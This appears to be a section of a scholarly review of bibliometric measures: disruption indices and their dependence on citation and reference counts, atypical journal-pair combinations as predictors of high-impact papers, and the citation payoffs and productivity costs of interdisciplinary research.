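These are very high scores for 1D, and reference count clearly doesn't explain them. Citation count might, but Huang and Xie don't report trying it as a predictor. If a reference has 100 citations and a focal paper has 10, 8 of them from papers that don't cite the reference, the focal paper's score is (8 − 2) / (8 + 2 + 98), or about 0.06. A focal paper with 1,000 citations, including one from each of the 100 papers that cite the reference, scores (900 − 100) / 1,000, or 0.80, although nobody has stopped citing the older work.

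So a heavily cited paper gets a high 1D almost automatically, unless its references are also heavily cited. Prize-winning papers are heavily cited, which could explain much of what the table shows. Larger teams' papers also receive more citations, so 1D could rise with team size just because citations do.

### The reply of October 2026

Lin and colleagues replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. Their main example is the 1995 paper by Davis and colleagues on condensation in sodium, which the 2019 study had used to illustrate developmental work. The 1995 paper's D in OpenAlex is −0.55, but its 1D is +0.61.

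The scores for single references show why. The paper scores −0.59 against its most cited reference, the first demonstration of condensation, in rubidium, and −0.04 against a parallel experiment with lithium. But it scores +0.89 against a magnetic-trap paper with about 350 citations, and +0.96 against an optical-trap paper with about 150. These scores count equally in 1D, though the rubidium paper has more than 5,000 citations and is plainly the one Davis and colleagues were building on.

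The same thing happens across the 511 Nobel papers that Lin and colleagues could score. Of these, 107 had a negative D, and 106 of those had a positive 1D. Because 1D classifies almost no Nobel papers as developmental, it can't be used to compare how much developmental work large and small teams produce.

Part of the reason is arithmetic. Let N be the number of papers that cite the focal paper, C the number that cite the reference, and a the number that cite both. Then i = N − a, j = a and k = C − a, so

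d = (N − 2a) / (N + C − a)

This falls as a rises. But a can't be larger than C, since only C papers cite the reference at all. Setting a = C gives the lowest possible score:

d ≥ 1 − 2C/N

If the focal paper has 100 citations and the reference has 10, d can't fall below 1 − 20/100, or 0.8, even if every paper that cites the reference also cites the focal paper. For d to be negative, the reference must have more than half as many citations as the focal paper. Most reference lists contain a few famous works and many obscure ones, and for a well-cited paper the obscure ones raise the average d.

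The bound barely constrains d for an ordinary paper. If a paper has 8 citations and its references have hundreds each, d can be positive or negative and is usually close to zero. The problem is worst for famous papers, the ones Huang and Xie used to validate 1D.

An obvious repair is to weight each reference by its citations. Huang and Xie define a weighted version of 1D, but all the results they present use the unweighted one. Lin and colleagues give approximate citation counts for four of the Davis paper's references. Across those four, the unweighted average is +0.31 and the weighted average is about −0.34. This is a rough calculation from 4 of 12 references, but it suggests that weighting would make the paper developmental again. Neither group reports how the weighted version varies with team size.

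Lin and colleagues also dispute the validation. Nobel papers are overrepresented at both ends of the D scale, by three to six times among strongly developmental work and by more than ten times among highly disruptive work. Those at the developmental end lower D's AUC. When Lin and colleagues used only the distance from zero, the AUC for Nobel papers rose from 0.78 to 0.89, against 0.97 for 1D. So more than half of 1D's advantage comes from treating both kinds of important paper alike. They ran this test only on Nobel papers, but it would be more revealing for the *Science* breakthroughs, where an AUC of 0.26 means that D usually ranks them below ordinary papers.

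### Should a breakthrough count as disruptive?

Whether that 0.26 is a failure depends on what breakthroughs are like. Huang and Xie expect a good measure of disruption to rank them highly, although they concede that prizes can also reward influence or importance. They add that the larger teams behind Nobel papers (6.45 authors on average, against 2.22 in the comparison group) would be odd if large teams seldom broke new ground. (An average is easy to distort here. One paper with 1,000 authors would add about two to the mean of 468 papers.)

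Newig, Rose and colleagues argue in *Rethinking scientific progress in the social sciences* that disruption and progress are different things. They hold that science mostly advances by accumulation, and that even revolutions keep much of what came before, as when Newtonian mechanics survived as a special case within relativity. They cite an analysis of 761 major discoveries that found virtually all of them to be cumulative. Another study, of 335 breakthrough articles, classed the great majority as normal science, the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's term for work within an accepted framework. If this is right, D's scoring of many breakthroughs as developmental may be correct, and a measure that scores nearly all of them as disruptive probably measures something else, such as fame.

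Newig and colleagues also warn that a high D can come from work that only looks new, or from a fragmented field whose members don't cite the same literature. This is a reason not to read the 2019 result as favorable to small teams. They are writing mainly about the social sciences, where they think both problems are common.

### Comparing papers with the same number of references

The two groups that published in October 2026 also disagree about whether D depends on reference count at all. Huang and Xie find that D falls steeply as reference count rises, but Lin and colleagues compare papers with the same team size and find no consistent trend.

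Their samples differ. Huang and Xie used 47 million publications of all kinds from before 2020, each with at least five references and one citation. Lin and colleagues used 9.4 million journal articles from 1900 to 2015 and don't state a minimum number of references or say how else they narrowed the sample. The fall that Huang and Xie report occurs below about 30 references, so a sample with fewer short reference lists would show less of it.

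Leibel and Bornmann found a third pattern. When they fitted the Petersen model to papers with at least ten references, longer reference lists were associated with higher D. Dilution should have this effect when the average score is below zero, as it is in their sample. D can therefore fall, stay flat or rise with reference count, depending on which papers a study includes. It is too strong to claim either that D has no systematic dependence on list length or that longer lists always lower it.

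The groups agree more about 1D. Lin and colleagues find that it rises with the number of references when team size is held constant, and Huang and Xie concede in their supplement that it increases over much of the range. This matters for their main result because the largest teams have the longest reference lists. Huang and Xie don't report whether 1D still rises with team size among papers with the same number of references.

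Lin and colleagues made that comparison for D. Among papers with exactly 20 references, those with several authors were more likely than solo papers to be in the most developmental 5%, and those with ten or more authors were especially likely to be. The same held at 30 and 40 references. This is a better test than deleting references because it compares real papers with their reference lists intact. However, it pools more than a century of papers with no reported adjustment for year, and the solo papers are older on average.

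The reply also covers only half of the 2019 claim. Lin and colleagues show that large teams are more likely to produce strongly developmental work, but they don't report which teams write the most disruptive 5% of papers. Large teams could be overrepresented at both extremes, because papers with more citations tend to have scores further from zero in either direction. A direct test would compare the top 5% across team sizes, among papers from the same field and year with the same number of references. Neither group has reported one, and Huang and Xie don't appear to have answered the reply yet.

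## Do unusual combinations of earlier work predict high impact?

Unusual combinations of earlier work predict high impact, mainly when a paper adds a few of them to an otherwise conventional reference list. Papers with less conventional reference lists become hits at about the average rate if they contain unusual combinations, and at less than half that rate if they don't. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013) found this pattern in 17.9 million Web of Science articles published between 1950 and 2000. The result holds up reasonably well as an average across science, but it is much less certain that the measure detects unusual ideas rather than just unusual pairs of journals.

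### How the score works

The method uses each journal as a stand-in for an area of knowledge. It has five steps:

1. Take a paper's reference list and form every possible pair of references.
2. Replace each reference with the journal it appeared in, which gives a list of journal pairs.
3. Do this for every paper published in the same year, and count how often each journal pair occurs.
4. Shuffle the citations at random and count again. Uzzi and colleagues made ten shuffled networks, in which every paper kept the same number of references, the same number of citations and the same timing of both.
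5. Compare the real count with the average count in the shuffled networks.

The comparison gives each journal pair a z-score:

z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation

Suppose authors cite two journals together 30 times in a year, while the shuffled networks average 50 with a standard deviation of 5. Then z = (30 − 50) / 5 = −4. A negative score means an atypical combination, and a positive score means a conventional one.

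The comparison with chance is needed because heavily cited journals often appear together by chance. One example is a 1980 chemistry paper on cannabis compounds, which cites 11 articles and so has 55 pairs. Two of the journals it cites, *Tetrahedron* and *Experientia*, were cited together 454 times that year. The *Journal of the American Chemical Society* and *Life Sciences* were cited together almost as often, 469 times. Chance would have produced 256 pairings of the first two journals, so that pair is conventional, but 3,147 pairings of the second two, so that pair is atypical.

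Uzzi and colleagues then summarize each paper with two numbers. The median z measures how conventional its typical combination is, and the 10th-percentile z measures "tail novelty", or how unusual its more unusual combinations are. A paper has high conventionality if its median z is in the upper half of all papers, and high tail novelty if its 10th-percentile z is below zero.

These definitions set very different standards. In the 1990s, half of all papers had a median z above 99.5 and only 2.67% had a median below zero, so a paper with "low conventionality" is usually still conventional compared with chance.

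### The four types of paper

Combining the two measures gives four types of paper. Here a hit is a paper among the 5% most cited in the whole data set eight years after publication, so the average hit rate is 5 in 100. The papers were published from 1990 to 2000.

| Conventionality | Tail novelty | Share of papers | Hits per 100 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 6.7% | 9.11 |
| High | Low | 44% | 5.82 |
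| Low | High | 26% | 5.33 |
| Low | Low | 23% | 2.05 |

Papers with a highly conventional core and a small unusual part (tail novelty) have the highest hit rate. Tail novelty is associated with more hits whether or not the core is conventional. Without a conventional core, though, papers with tail novelty only reach about the average hit rate, slightly below conventional papers without tail novelty.

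The mixed type is also rare. Multiplying the shares by the hit rates shows that it supplies about 12% of all hits, while conventional papers without tail novelty supply about half. (The shares are approximate. They put high tail novelty at 33% of papers, whereas the study elsewhere gives 41% for the 1990s.)

Hits are defined across all of science, so fields with many citations will have more hits. Uzzi and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with controls for field. Papers with tail novelty were more often hits at every level of conventionality. Hits also became more common as conventionality rose to somewhere between the 85th and 95th percentiles, and less common above that. These results held when they controlled for the number of references and when they measured the tail at the 1st, 5th or 20th percentile.

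The abstract's phrase "nearly universal" somewhat overstates how common the pattern is. The mixed type had the highest hit rate in 64.4% of 243 subfields, well above the roughly 25% expected by chance with four types, and it came first or second in 86.3%. But another type did best in more than a third of subfields.

### Teams and unusual combinations

Teams produce unusual combinations more often than solo authors do. Uzzi and colleagues found high tail novelty in 36.1% of solo papers, 39.8% of papers by two authors and 49.7% of papers by three or more. The claim that teams are 37.7% more likely than solo authors to insert novel combinations comes from comparing the last figure with the first, a gap of 13.6 percentage points. Median conventionality hardly differed between the groups, so teams added unusual combinations without giving up the conventional core.

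Benjamin Jones, who proposed the burden-of-knowledge theory, co-wrote the study, which suggests that teams ease the burden by connecting their members' specialties. The percentages are unadjusted, though, so some of the gap may come from differences between fields that favour large teams and those that don't.

The relationship between team size and novelty also changes direction within the category "three or more authors". Wu and colleagues applied the same measure to each team size separately in their 2019 study. Novelty rose with each additional author, but by less each time, up to about ten authors, then fell sharply to below the level of solo papers.

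They also tried two measures that don't use journals: rare combinations of subject codes in 241,648 physics papers, and rare combinations of medical subject headings in 8.2 million biomedical papers. On both measures, each additional author again added less novelty than the one before. This makes it more likely that larger teams do bring more subjects together, at least within the range of team sizes that covers most papers.

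As the number of authors rises from one to ten, papers draw on more unusual combinations of earlier work, but their disruption scores fall. Combining sources in unusual ways is evidently different from breaking with earlier work, and a team with an advantage in one doesn't necessarily have an advantage in the other.

### Do journal pairs stand for ideas?

*How Atypical Combinations of Scientific Ideas Are Related to Impact* (Mukherjee, Uzzi and colleagues, 2017) illustrates its method with a 1995 geography paper on tropical cyclones over the South China Sea. The example also shows what can go wrong with the method. The table lists four pairs of journals cited in the geography paper, with the subjects of the cited articles.

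| Journal pair | Subjects of the cited articles | Observed | Expected | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature* and *Monthly Weather Review* | Pacific cyclones; Pacific and Australian cyclones | 2,226 | 3,779 | −24.6 |
| *Nature* and *Geographical Analysis* | Pacific cyclones; transport networks | 30 | 139 | −8.8 |
| *Monthly Weather Review* and *Geographical Analysis* | Pacific and Australian cyclones; transport networks | 2 | 6.2 | −1.4 |
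| *Journal of Climate* and *Geographical Analysis* | Pacific atmosphere; transport networks | 3 | 2.2 | +0.7 |

The most atypical pair joins articles on the same subject. It scores −24.6 because *Nature* publishes research from every field, so most people who cite it don't study the weather. The one combination that looks odd to a human reader, tropical weather with transport networks, gets much milder scores, from −8.8 to +0.7, and the positive score counts as slightly conventional.

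Journal size adds to the problem. *Nature* and *Monthly Weather Review* occur together 59% as often as chance predicts, and *Monthly Weather Review* and *Geographical Analysis* only 32% as often. The second shortfall is proportionally larger, but its z is much closer to zero because the counts are so small. A strongly negative z means that a shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance, but the two subjects may not be far apart.

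Boyack and Klavans (2014) repeated the main analysis with a different database, Scopus, and a different statistical test. *Co-citations in context* (Bradley, Devarakonda and colleagues, 2019) reports that they again found the mixed type to be more common among highly cited papers, but also found strong effects of discipline and journal. Three multidisciplinary journals accounted for 9.4% of all atypical combinations.

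Even so few could matter, because a single reference to a general journal could be enough to give a paper high tail novelty. In a list of 20 references, each reference belongs to 19 of the 190 pairs, which is exactly 10%. In a shorter list its share is higher, and papers in the 2013 study averaged about 17 indexed references. Authors who cite *Nature* may also be working on popular topics, which would bring them more citations whether or not they had combined anything unusual.

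Bradley and colleagues object mainly to the shuffling, which can replace a reference on quantum physics with one on entomology or classical literature, as long as the years match. When they shuffled one set of applied physics papers, the number of references to genetics rose from 1 to 1,496. Real authors mostly cite their own area. About 80% of the references in physical science papers are to physical science, whereas random choice would give 35%. Nearly any two journals in the same field will therefore appear together far more often than in the shuffled references, which probably explains why the median scores are so high.

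They therefore shuffled citations only within each of three fields (applied physics, immunology and metabolism), using papers from 1985, 1995 and 2005. The shuffled networks resembled real citation patterns much more closely, and the general pattern disappeared. Highly cited papers tended to be conventional only in immunology and metabolism, and novel only in applied physics. The results also changed with the cut-offs for a hit paper and for high novelty.

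This seriously challenges the claim of universality, although it covers only three fields. It also changes the question somewhat, because a combination that is unusual for science as a whole can be routine in immunology. It isn't obvious which kind of novelty should lead to more citations.

Ten shuffles are also rather few; Bradley and colleagues ran 1,000. In 1995, authors cited pairs of articles from the *International Journal of Climatology* 402 times, against an expected count of 0.1. That means the pair appeared once in one of the ten shuffled networks and never in the other nine, which gives a z-score of 1,340. The pair is obviously conventional, but the size of its score is close to meaningless, and the conventionality ranking depends on that size.

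### First-ever combinations

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, avoided shuffling altogether. They counted a journal pair as novel only if no paper since 1980 had cited the two journals together. They then gave more weight to pairs that were harder to make, judging difficulty by how often authors had cited each journal alongside the same third journals in the previous three years:

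novelty = the sum, over all new pairs, of (1 − cosine similarity)

Suppose authors had cited journal A alongside three other journals 3, 0 and 5 times, and journal B alongside the same three 6, 2 and 3 times. The cosine similarity is (3×6 + 0×2 + 5×3) / (√34 × √49) = 33/40.8, or 0.81. Because A and B have been cited alongside similar journals, combining them adds only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 to the paper's score, compared with 1 for two journals that have never been cited alongside the same journal.

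The analysis covered research articles from 2001. Of those with enough references to score, 89% contained no new pair. More than half of the rest contained only one.

Novel papers were riskier. They were more likely to end up with very few citations, but in the long run they were also more likely to be among the most cited 1%. They took longer to gain recognition, and over a short citation window they were less likely to be top-cited. They also tended to appear in journals with lower impact factors than expected. Their extra citations came from other fields, and they had no significant advantage in their own field.

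Delayed recognition affects the earlier result too, because Uzzi and colleagues counted citations for only eight years. Wang and colleagues illustrate the delay with a 2004 paper by Denk and Horstmann on a method for imaging brain tissue in three dimensions, which later helped researchers map connections between neurons. The paper didn't reach the most cited 1% in biology until 2012.

The same paper illustrates a weakness of the measure. The paper cites 19 journals, which makes 171 pairs. Nine of these pairs were new, and all nine involve *Nature Materials*, which started only in 2002. A young journal has been cited alongside few others, so almost any pairing with it will be new and will also be rated as difficult. The imaging method was a real advance, but the paper scored in the top 1% for novelty partly because one journal it cited was young.

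A pair counted only if other authors used it again within three years. This condition removes trivial combinations but also some that failed, so it too could favour novel papers. Wang and colleagues checked whether their main results depended on it and describe the checks in an appendix.

Some of the evidence on rare combinations is unfavourable. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Azoulay and colleagues that measured novelty by unusual pairs of medical subject headings instead of pairs of journals. The more unusual papers drew citations from a wider range of sources but received fewer citations in total. They also cite an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, in which evaluators gave lower scores to research proposals that combined subject headings in new ways. If funders generally do the same, some unusual combinations never become papers, and those that do may be better than average as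 a result.

### Atypical papers and later disruption

Lin, Evans and Wu (2022), in *New directions in science emerge from disconnection and discord*, compared atypicality with D for papers in the Microsoft catalogue. They confirmed that a mixture of conventional and atypical references best predicts high citations, but found that disruption was most likely among highly atypical papers, those with a median z below zero. Of these, 61% were disruptive, compared with 36% of conventional papers.

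Across all papers, however, the correlation between median z and D was only −0.05. The two results are compatible because highly atypical papers are rare. They made up 2.3% of the total, and their share fell from 3.9% in 1970 to 1.4% in 2000. How conventional a paper is, therefore, is a poor predictor of how disruptive it will be, unless the paper is highly atypical.

Some of the link may also come from how the scores are calculated. If a biology paper cites an article in a geology journal, later biologists who cite the biology paper have little reason to cite the geology article as well. Fewer papers then cite both, which raises D even if the biology paper hasn't replaced any earlier work.

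Lin and colleagues use Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA as their main example of an atypical and disruptive paper, and Baltimore's 1970 paper on making DNA from RNA as its conventional counterpart. The median z is 4.8 for Watson and Crick's paper and 266.3 for Baltimore's. Watson and Crick's paper is therefore not highly atypical by Lin and colleagues' own definition, because its median is above zero.

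A bigger problem with the example is that the atypical pairs they list for the DNA paper are probably a database error. The pairs involve the *Journal of Geophysical Research* and the *Quarterly Journal of the Royal Meteorological Society*, but the six numbered references in the printed paper are to work on nucleic acids and related molecules, and none is to either journal. One bad record hardly affects a study of millions of papers, but the scores for old papers with short reference lists need checking by hand.

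The evidence on timing is stronger. D typically took about ten years to approach its final value, and the share of disruptive citations to atypical papers kept growing over the decades. Wang and colleagues also found delayed recognition, using a different measure and database.

The combinations that count as atypical also change over time. Mark Granovetter's 1973 paper on social networks, *The Strength of Weak Ties*, cited both sociology and mathematical biophysics. This combination was more unusual then than it is now, partly because the paper was so successful. A combination can therefore look conventional in later data because it was successful.

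### Comparing the scores with people's judgement

*A review on the novelty measurements of academic papers* (2025) distinguishes direct tests of novelty scores from indirect ones. Direct tests compare a score with what experts, or the researchers themselves, think of the work. In one such test, scores correlated significantly with researchers' own reports of innovation in theory, material and phenomenon. An indirect test may check whether the score predicts citations, but it would be circular to validate a measure this way and then use the same result to show that novelty leads to impact.

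Recent direct tests have given mixed results. *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* (2026) scores papers by the distance between the pieces of knowledge they combine, and compares the scores with the papers' labels. Papers labelled "interesting hypothesis" scored about 14% higher than the comparison group, and those labelled "new drug target" about 9% higher. Papers labelled "new finding" or "technical advance" did not score significantly higher. The result for technical advances is imprecise, but if it is right, such a measure may miss new methods, which often make a paper disruptive.

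*An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026) shows that even expert ratings are hard to interpret. It uses reviewers' scores from the 2022 and 2023 editions of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. It selects the 100 papers rated highest and the 100 rated lowest for technical novelty, and does the same for empirical novelty, keeping only papers on which the reviewers largely agreed. One automated system, RAG-Novelty, appeared to separate the two groups.

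But the conference had accepted almost all the highly rated papers and rejected almost all the others. The novelty group matched the acceptance decision for 93.5% of papers in one sample and 97% in the other, so a system that detected only general quality would have done just as well. Among accepted papers alone, none of the systems' scores correlated significantly with the reviewers' ratings.

Only 89 accepted papers remained in one sample and 96 in the other, and nearly all of them came from the highly rated group. With so little variation in the ratings, even a good measure of novelty might have shown no correlation. The lack of correlation therefore doesn't show that the systems fail to detect novelty.

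## Does interdisciplinary research pay off?

Interdisciplinary research often gets slightly more citations than other research, but the difference can take years to appear, and researchers who do a lot of interdisciplinary work publish fewer papers. Governments fund it mainly for its benefit to science as a whole, which is much less certain than the gain in citations.

Earlier studies reached widely different conclusions. Levitt and Thelwall found that natural-science articles in journals assigned to several disciplines received roughly half as many citations as other articles. Steele and Stier found that forestry articles with more diverse references received more citations. *Beyond citation-based metrics* (2026) still describes the effect of interdisciplinarity on citations as one of the most contested questions in the science of science. Much of the disagreement arises because studies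 measure different things.

### Variety, balance and distance

Researchers usually measure a paper's interdisciplinarity by sorting its references into fields. Variety is the number of fields. Balance is how evenly the references are spread among them. Distance, which most of the studies call disparity, is how different the fields are, judged by whom they cite or who cites them. Work can score high on one measure and low on another. *Benefits and detriments of interdisciplinarity on early career scientists' performance* (2022) gives the example of a researcher who combines few but distant subjects, such as geriatric and sports psychology.

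The most common way to combine all three in one number is Rao–Stirling diversity:

Rao–Stirling diversity = the sum of p(i) · p(j) · d(i,j) over all ordered pairs of different fields

Here p(i) is the share of references in field i, and d(i,j) is the distance between fields i and j, from 0 to 1. "Ordered" means that each pair counts twice, once in each direction. For two fields at a distance of 0.8, an even split of references gives 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and an 80/20 split gives 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.256.

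| Fields | Split of references | Distance between fields | Rao–Stirling diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50/50 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 80/20 | 0.8 | 0.256 |
| 2 | 50/50 | 0.512 | 0.256 |
| 3 | one third each | 0.8 | 0.533 |

The second and third papers have the same score, but one borrows a little from a distant field and the other draws equally on two closer ones. If these strategies lead to different results, the combined score won't show the difference. They may also be different kinds of work. *Betweenness and diversity in journal citation networks as measures of interdisciplinarity* (2017) notes that in an extremely lopsided combination, one discipline may only be providing a service to the other.

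All these measures depend on how the database divides science into fields, and those divisions change. A successful interdisciplinary area can become a discipline itself, just as atypical combinations can become common. Work in that area then no longer looks interdisciplinary.

### Do distant combinations attract more citations?

Larivière, Haustein and Börner (2015) provide the most favourable evidence in *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact*. They sorted the references of 9.2 million papers into 554 subdisciplines and examined every pair of subdisciplines that at least 30 papers had cited together. For each pair, they compared how often those papers were cited with the average for all papers citing the first subdiscipline and with the average for all papers citing the second.

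The papers beat both averages in 69.9% of pairs and neither in only 3.3%. The advantage grew with distance, from 1.26 times the expected number of citations for papers citing the closest tenth of pairs to 1.72 times for those citing the most distant tenth. The median rose less, from 1.20 to 1.50, and was almost flat across the four most distant groups, where a few highly cited pairs pulled up the average.

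The largest ratio in the study was 27.5, for papers citing research on both child abuse and leukaemia. This combination is unlikely to be so fruitful. Pairs needed only 30 papers to be included, so one or two very highly cited papers could produce a ratio like that.

The method also makes interdisciplinary pairs look better than they are. A paper that cites two subdisciplines counts toward one pair, while a paper that cites 20 counts toward 190. Papers that cite many subdisciplines tend to be highly cited anyway, partly because they include review articles and other papers with long reference lists. They therefore raise the averages for most pairs, probably most of all for distant ones. Larivière and colleagues did not control for reference list length, so their result doesn't mean that adding a distant field would benefit 70% of papers.

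The same pair of fields can also do well by one field's citation standard and badly by the other's. A humanities paper that cites medical research will probably receive more citations than most humanities papers, because medical researchers publish and cite so much, while a medical paper that cites the humanities will probably receive fewer than most medical papers. Some of the apparent payoff from crossing fields therefore comes from reaching a larger audience.

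### Why the component and the citation window matter

Yegros-Yegros, Rafols and D'Este (2015), in *Does Interdisciplinary Research Lead to Higher Citation Impact?*, tested variety, balance and distance separately, using 62,408 articles from 2005 in cell biology, electrical engineering, food science, and atomic and molecular physics. They compared each article's citations over five years with its field's average and controlled for the number of authors, institutions and countries.

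Rao–Stirling diversity had no significant relationship with citations, but its components did. Papers that cited more fields (variety) received more citations, while papers that spread their references more evenly across fields (balance) or cited fields less related to each other (distance) received fewer. A paper one standard deviation above average in variety scored roughly 0.17 standard deviations higher on the citation measure. The corresponding drops were 0.10 for balance and 0.05 for distance.

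They also found an inverted U for each component: citations rise up to a point and then fall. In the fitted curves, citations peak at a variety of about 18 fields, while the average paper cites eight or nine. On scales from 0 to 1, they peak at a balance of about 0.44 and a distance of about 0.29, while the averages are 0.81 and 0.58. For most papers, then, citations rise with variety and fall with balance and distance.

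Yegros-Yegros and colleagues conclude that "proximal" interdisciplinarity, which borrows mainly from neighbouring fields, is rewarded more than "distal" interdisciplinarity, which draws heavily on remote ones. But their distance measure averages over the fields a paper cites and ignores how many references each field gets. One reference to a remote field counts as much as twenty, so the measure alone can't identify papers that draw heavily on distant work.

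Wang, Thijs and Glänzel (2015), in *Interdisciplinarity and Impact*, reached a different conclusion about distance. (Jian Wang also led the study of first-ever journal pairs.) They compared 646,669 articles from 2001 with others in the same journal, controlling for the number of authors, pages and references. The percentages in the table show the difference in citations for each standard deviation of the component.

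| Study | Citation window | More variety | More balance | More distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yegros-Yegros and colleagues | 5 years | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| Wang and colleagues | 3 years | 1.3% lower | No clear difference | 2.4% lower |
| Wang and colleagues | 13 years | 1.5% higher | 2.5% lower | 5.8% higher |

Distant references made papers look worse after three years, but the same papers looked better after thirteen. This probably explains part of the disagreement, since a five-year window may be too short for distant combinations to gain recognition.

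Yegros-Yegros and colleagues put more weight on another difference. Wang's group derived its components statistically from seven overlapping measures, which makes it unclear exactly what each component means. The objection is reasonable for variety and balance, but the distance component is almost the same as the measure Yegros-Yegros and colleagues used. The choice of controls could also matter. In the five-year data, the correlation between distance and citations was slightly positive before any controls and negative afterwards.

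Both studies found that balanced papers do worse, which fits the earlier finding that hit papers often add a few unusual combinations to a conventional core. But the measure behind Wang's balance component is strongly associated with short reference lists, and when the regression used that measure directly and controlled for list length, it was not significantly related to citations. The evidence that balanced papers do worse is therefore weaker than the agreement between the two studies suggests.

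The long-term gain from distance is modest. In the same data, doubling the number of authors is associated with about 12% more citations, twice the gain from an extra standard deviation of distance. These estimates compare papers within a journal, so they leave out any effect of distance on where a paper gets published. If distant combinations tend to end up in less prominent journals, authors lose some citations that the estimates don't count.

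### Benefits that citations miss

Citations are a poor measure of some intended benefits of interdisciplinary research. Its supporters argue that it opens new lines of research and solves practical problems that no single discipline can handle. Designing an HIV prevention programme, for instance, requires an understanding of both the virus and people's behaviour, and a useful programme may attract few academic citations.

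Some evidence suggests that the most locally valuable research is not the most cited. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues cite a study of Colombia in which locally relevant research tended to have higher balance and distance but lower variety. In their own data, the opposite pattern attracted citations. They also cite a questionnaire in which biomedical researchers associated their most cited papers more with steady progress and synthesis than with surprise or disruption.

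Yegros-Yegros and colleagues suggest that the best level of interdisciplinarity could be higher for a research group than for a single paper, because a group can apply what it learned from a failed paper to later work. This is plausible, but they couldn't test it because they had data only on papers. Most claims about how interdisciplinary research benefits science are also hard to test, since it is difficult to trace a successful treatment or a new field back to the range of references in earlier papers.

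### Fewer papers and harder changes of direction

For individual researchers, the clearest drawback is lower output. In *Prominent but Less Productive*, Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2015; final version 2017) studied almost 900 scientists at research centres and their 32,000 articles. Scientists whose work spanned more numerous and more distant disciplines published fewer papers but received more citations. Their citations also varied more, so interdisciplinary work was also riskier.

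Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how employers judge scientists. If a scientist publishes 10% fewer papers and each receives 10% more citations, total citations barely change, but an employer who counts papers will see a decline. The trade-off also depends on a scientist's field and standing within it. Because all these scientists worked at research centres, they may have had more support for interdisciplinary work than most researchers do.

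The loss of output seems to begin well before a paper reaches a reviewer. In *Interdisciplinary research may lead to increased visibility but also depresses scholarly productivity*, Leahey (2017) reports that the largest hurdle comes while authors plan, coordinate and conduct the research. Researchers have to learn unfamiliar concepts, literatures and techniques, and teams have trouble communicating across disciplines. Peer review was less of a problem than she and her coauthors had expected.

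Leahey's *Outcomes and Impacts of Interdisciplinary Research* describes interviews with 18 scholars who had received fellowships to train in a new field. They too talked about the extra time this took. One, who moved between political philosophy and mathematics, called it "a bit of a stretch of the brain". These were established academics with dedicated funding, so learning a second field is slow even under good conditions.

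*The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) finds that the further researchers move from their earlier work, the less impact their new work tends to have. This pivot penalty appears across fields, career stages, levels of productivity, funding arrangements and different kinds of collaboration. The paper describes the difficulty of adapting as large and increasing. One of its co-authors is Benjamin Jones, whose burden-of-knowledge theory predicts that changing fields should get harder.

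Researchers may change topic because their earlier projects were going badly, which would exaggerate the penalty. But the penalty also appeared during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many changed topic in response to an outside event. Failing projects are therefore less likely to be the whole explanation, although researchers still chose whether to move.

The pivot penalty is evidence about the disadvantage of leaving one's expertise, and only indirectly about the value of combining fields, because researchers can do either without the other. A chemist and an economist can write an interdisciplinary paper together while each stays close to their own expertise, and a chemist who becomes an economist can write an entirely conventional economics paper.

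### How reviewers treat interdisciplinary work

Studies of published papers miss the manuscripts that reviewers rejected, so if reviewers are harder on interdisciplinary work, its citation record looks better than it should. Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy (2025), in *Evaluating interdisciplinary research*, avoided much of this problem by obtaining decisions on 128,950 manuscripts, including rejected ones, submitted to 62 journals owned by a physics publisher.

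They measured the interdisciplinarity of a paper's topic, judged from its title and abstract, separately from that of its knowledge base, judged from its references. For example, a paper on an ordinary physics question might cite work from computer science and biology. They scored both kinds of interdisciplinarity with a formula equivalent to Rao–Stirling diversity.

Each standard deviation increase in topic interdisciplinarity lowered the probability of acceptance by 1.2 percentage points, while each standard deviation increase in knowledge-base interdisciplinarity raised it by 0.9. The two tend to occur together, and when the model included both, each effect grew to about 2 points. Papers with broad topics fared little worse if they also had broad references. This may be because a broad question needs a broad range of evidence, or because reviewers from different disciplines expect papers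 to cite their own field's literature.

These differences are small, given that journals accepted slightly more than half of the manuscripts in the sample. At journals that covered several subjects or that the publisher classed as interdisciplinary, both kinds of interdisciplinarity were associated with better outcomes. At single-subject journals, both were associated with a lower chance of acceptance, although broad references did not lead to worse reviews. Xiang and colleagues advise authors to cite widely whatever the journal, which is hard to reconcile with the lower acceptance at single-subject journals.

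The publisher's records covered 224,259 manuscripts, but the study could score only those it found in OpenAlex. Many of the missing manuscripts were probably rejected and never published anywhere, so the true penalty on broad topics could be larger. The reference lists also came from OpenAlex, not from the submitted manuscripts. Authors often add references that reviewers ask for, so review may have broadened some of the lists.

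Funding decisions may be harsher on interdisciplinary work. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua found in 2016 that the more interdisciplinary a research proposal was, the less likely it was to receive funding. Xiang and colleagues point out that this study relied on the fields applicants named for themselves, which is closer to a measure of topic than of knowledge base. They also cite Seeber and colleagues, who found a smaller penalty when no disciplinary panel reviewed the proposals. But reviewing a proposal differs from reviewing a finished paper, because the reviewer has to guess whether the combination of fields will work instead of looking at the result.

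### Where the costs come from

It matters which of these drawbacks is largest, because they have different sources and removing one may leave the others in place. For example, AI copies might learn a second field more easily than people do but still face sceptical reviewers.

Many of the drawbacks of interdisciplinary research come from the limits of human learning and communication. A person who works alone across two fields has to learn both. A team can divide the learning, but its members then have to agree on terms, methods and standards of evidence, and often have to travel and follow two institutions' rules. Leahey's finding that most of the delay occurs before review suggests that these difficulties are substantial. The pivot penalty also suggests this, although part of it could come from a newcomer's lack of reputation rather than lack of knowledge.

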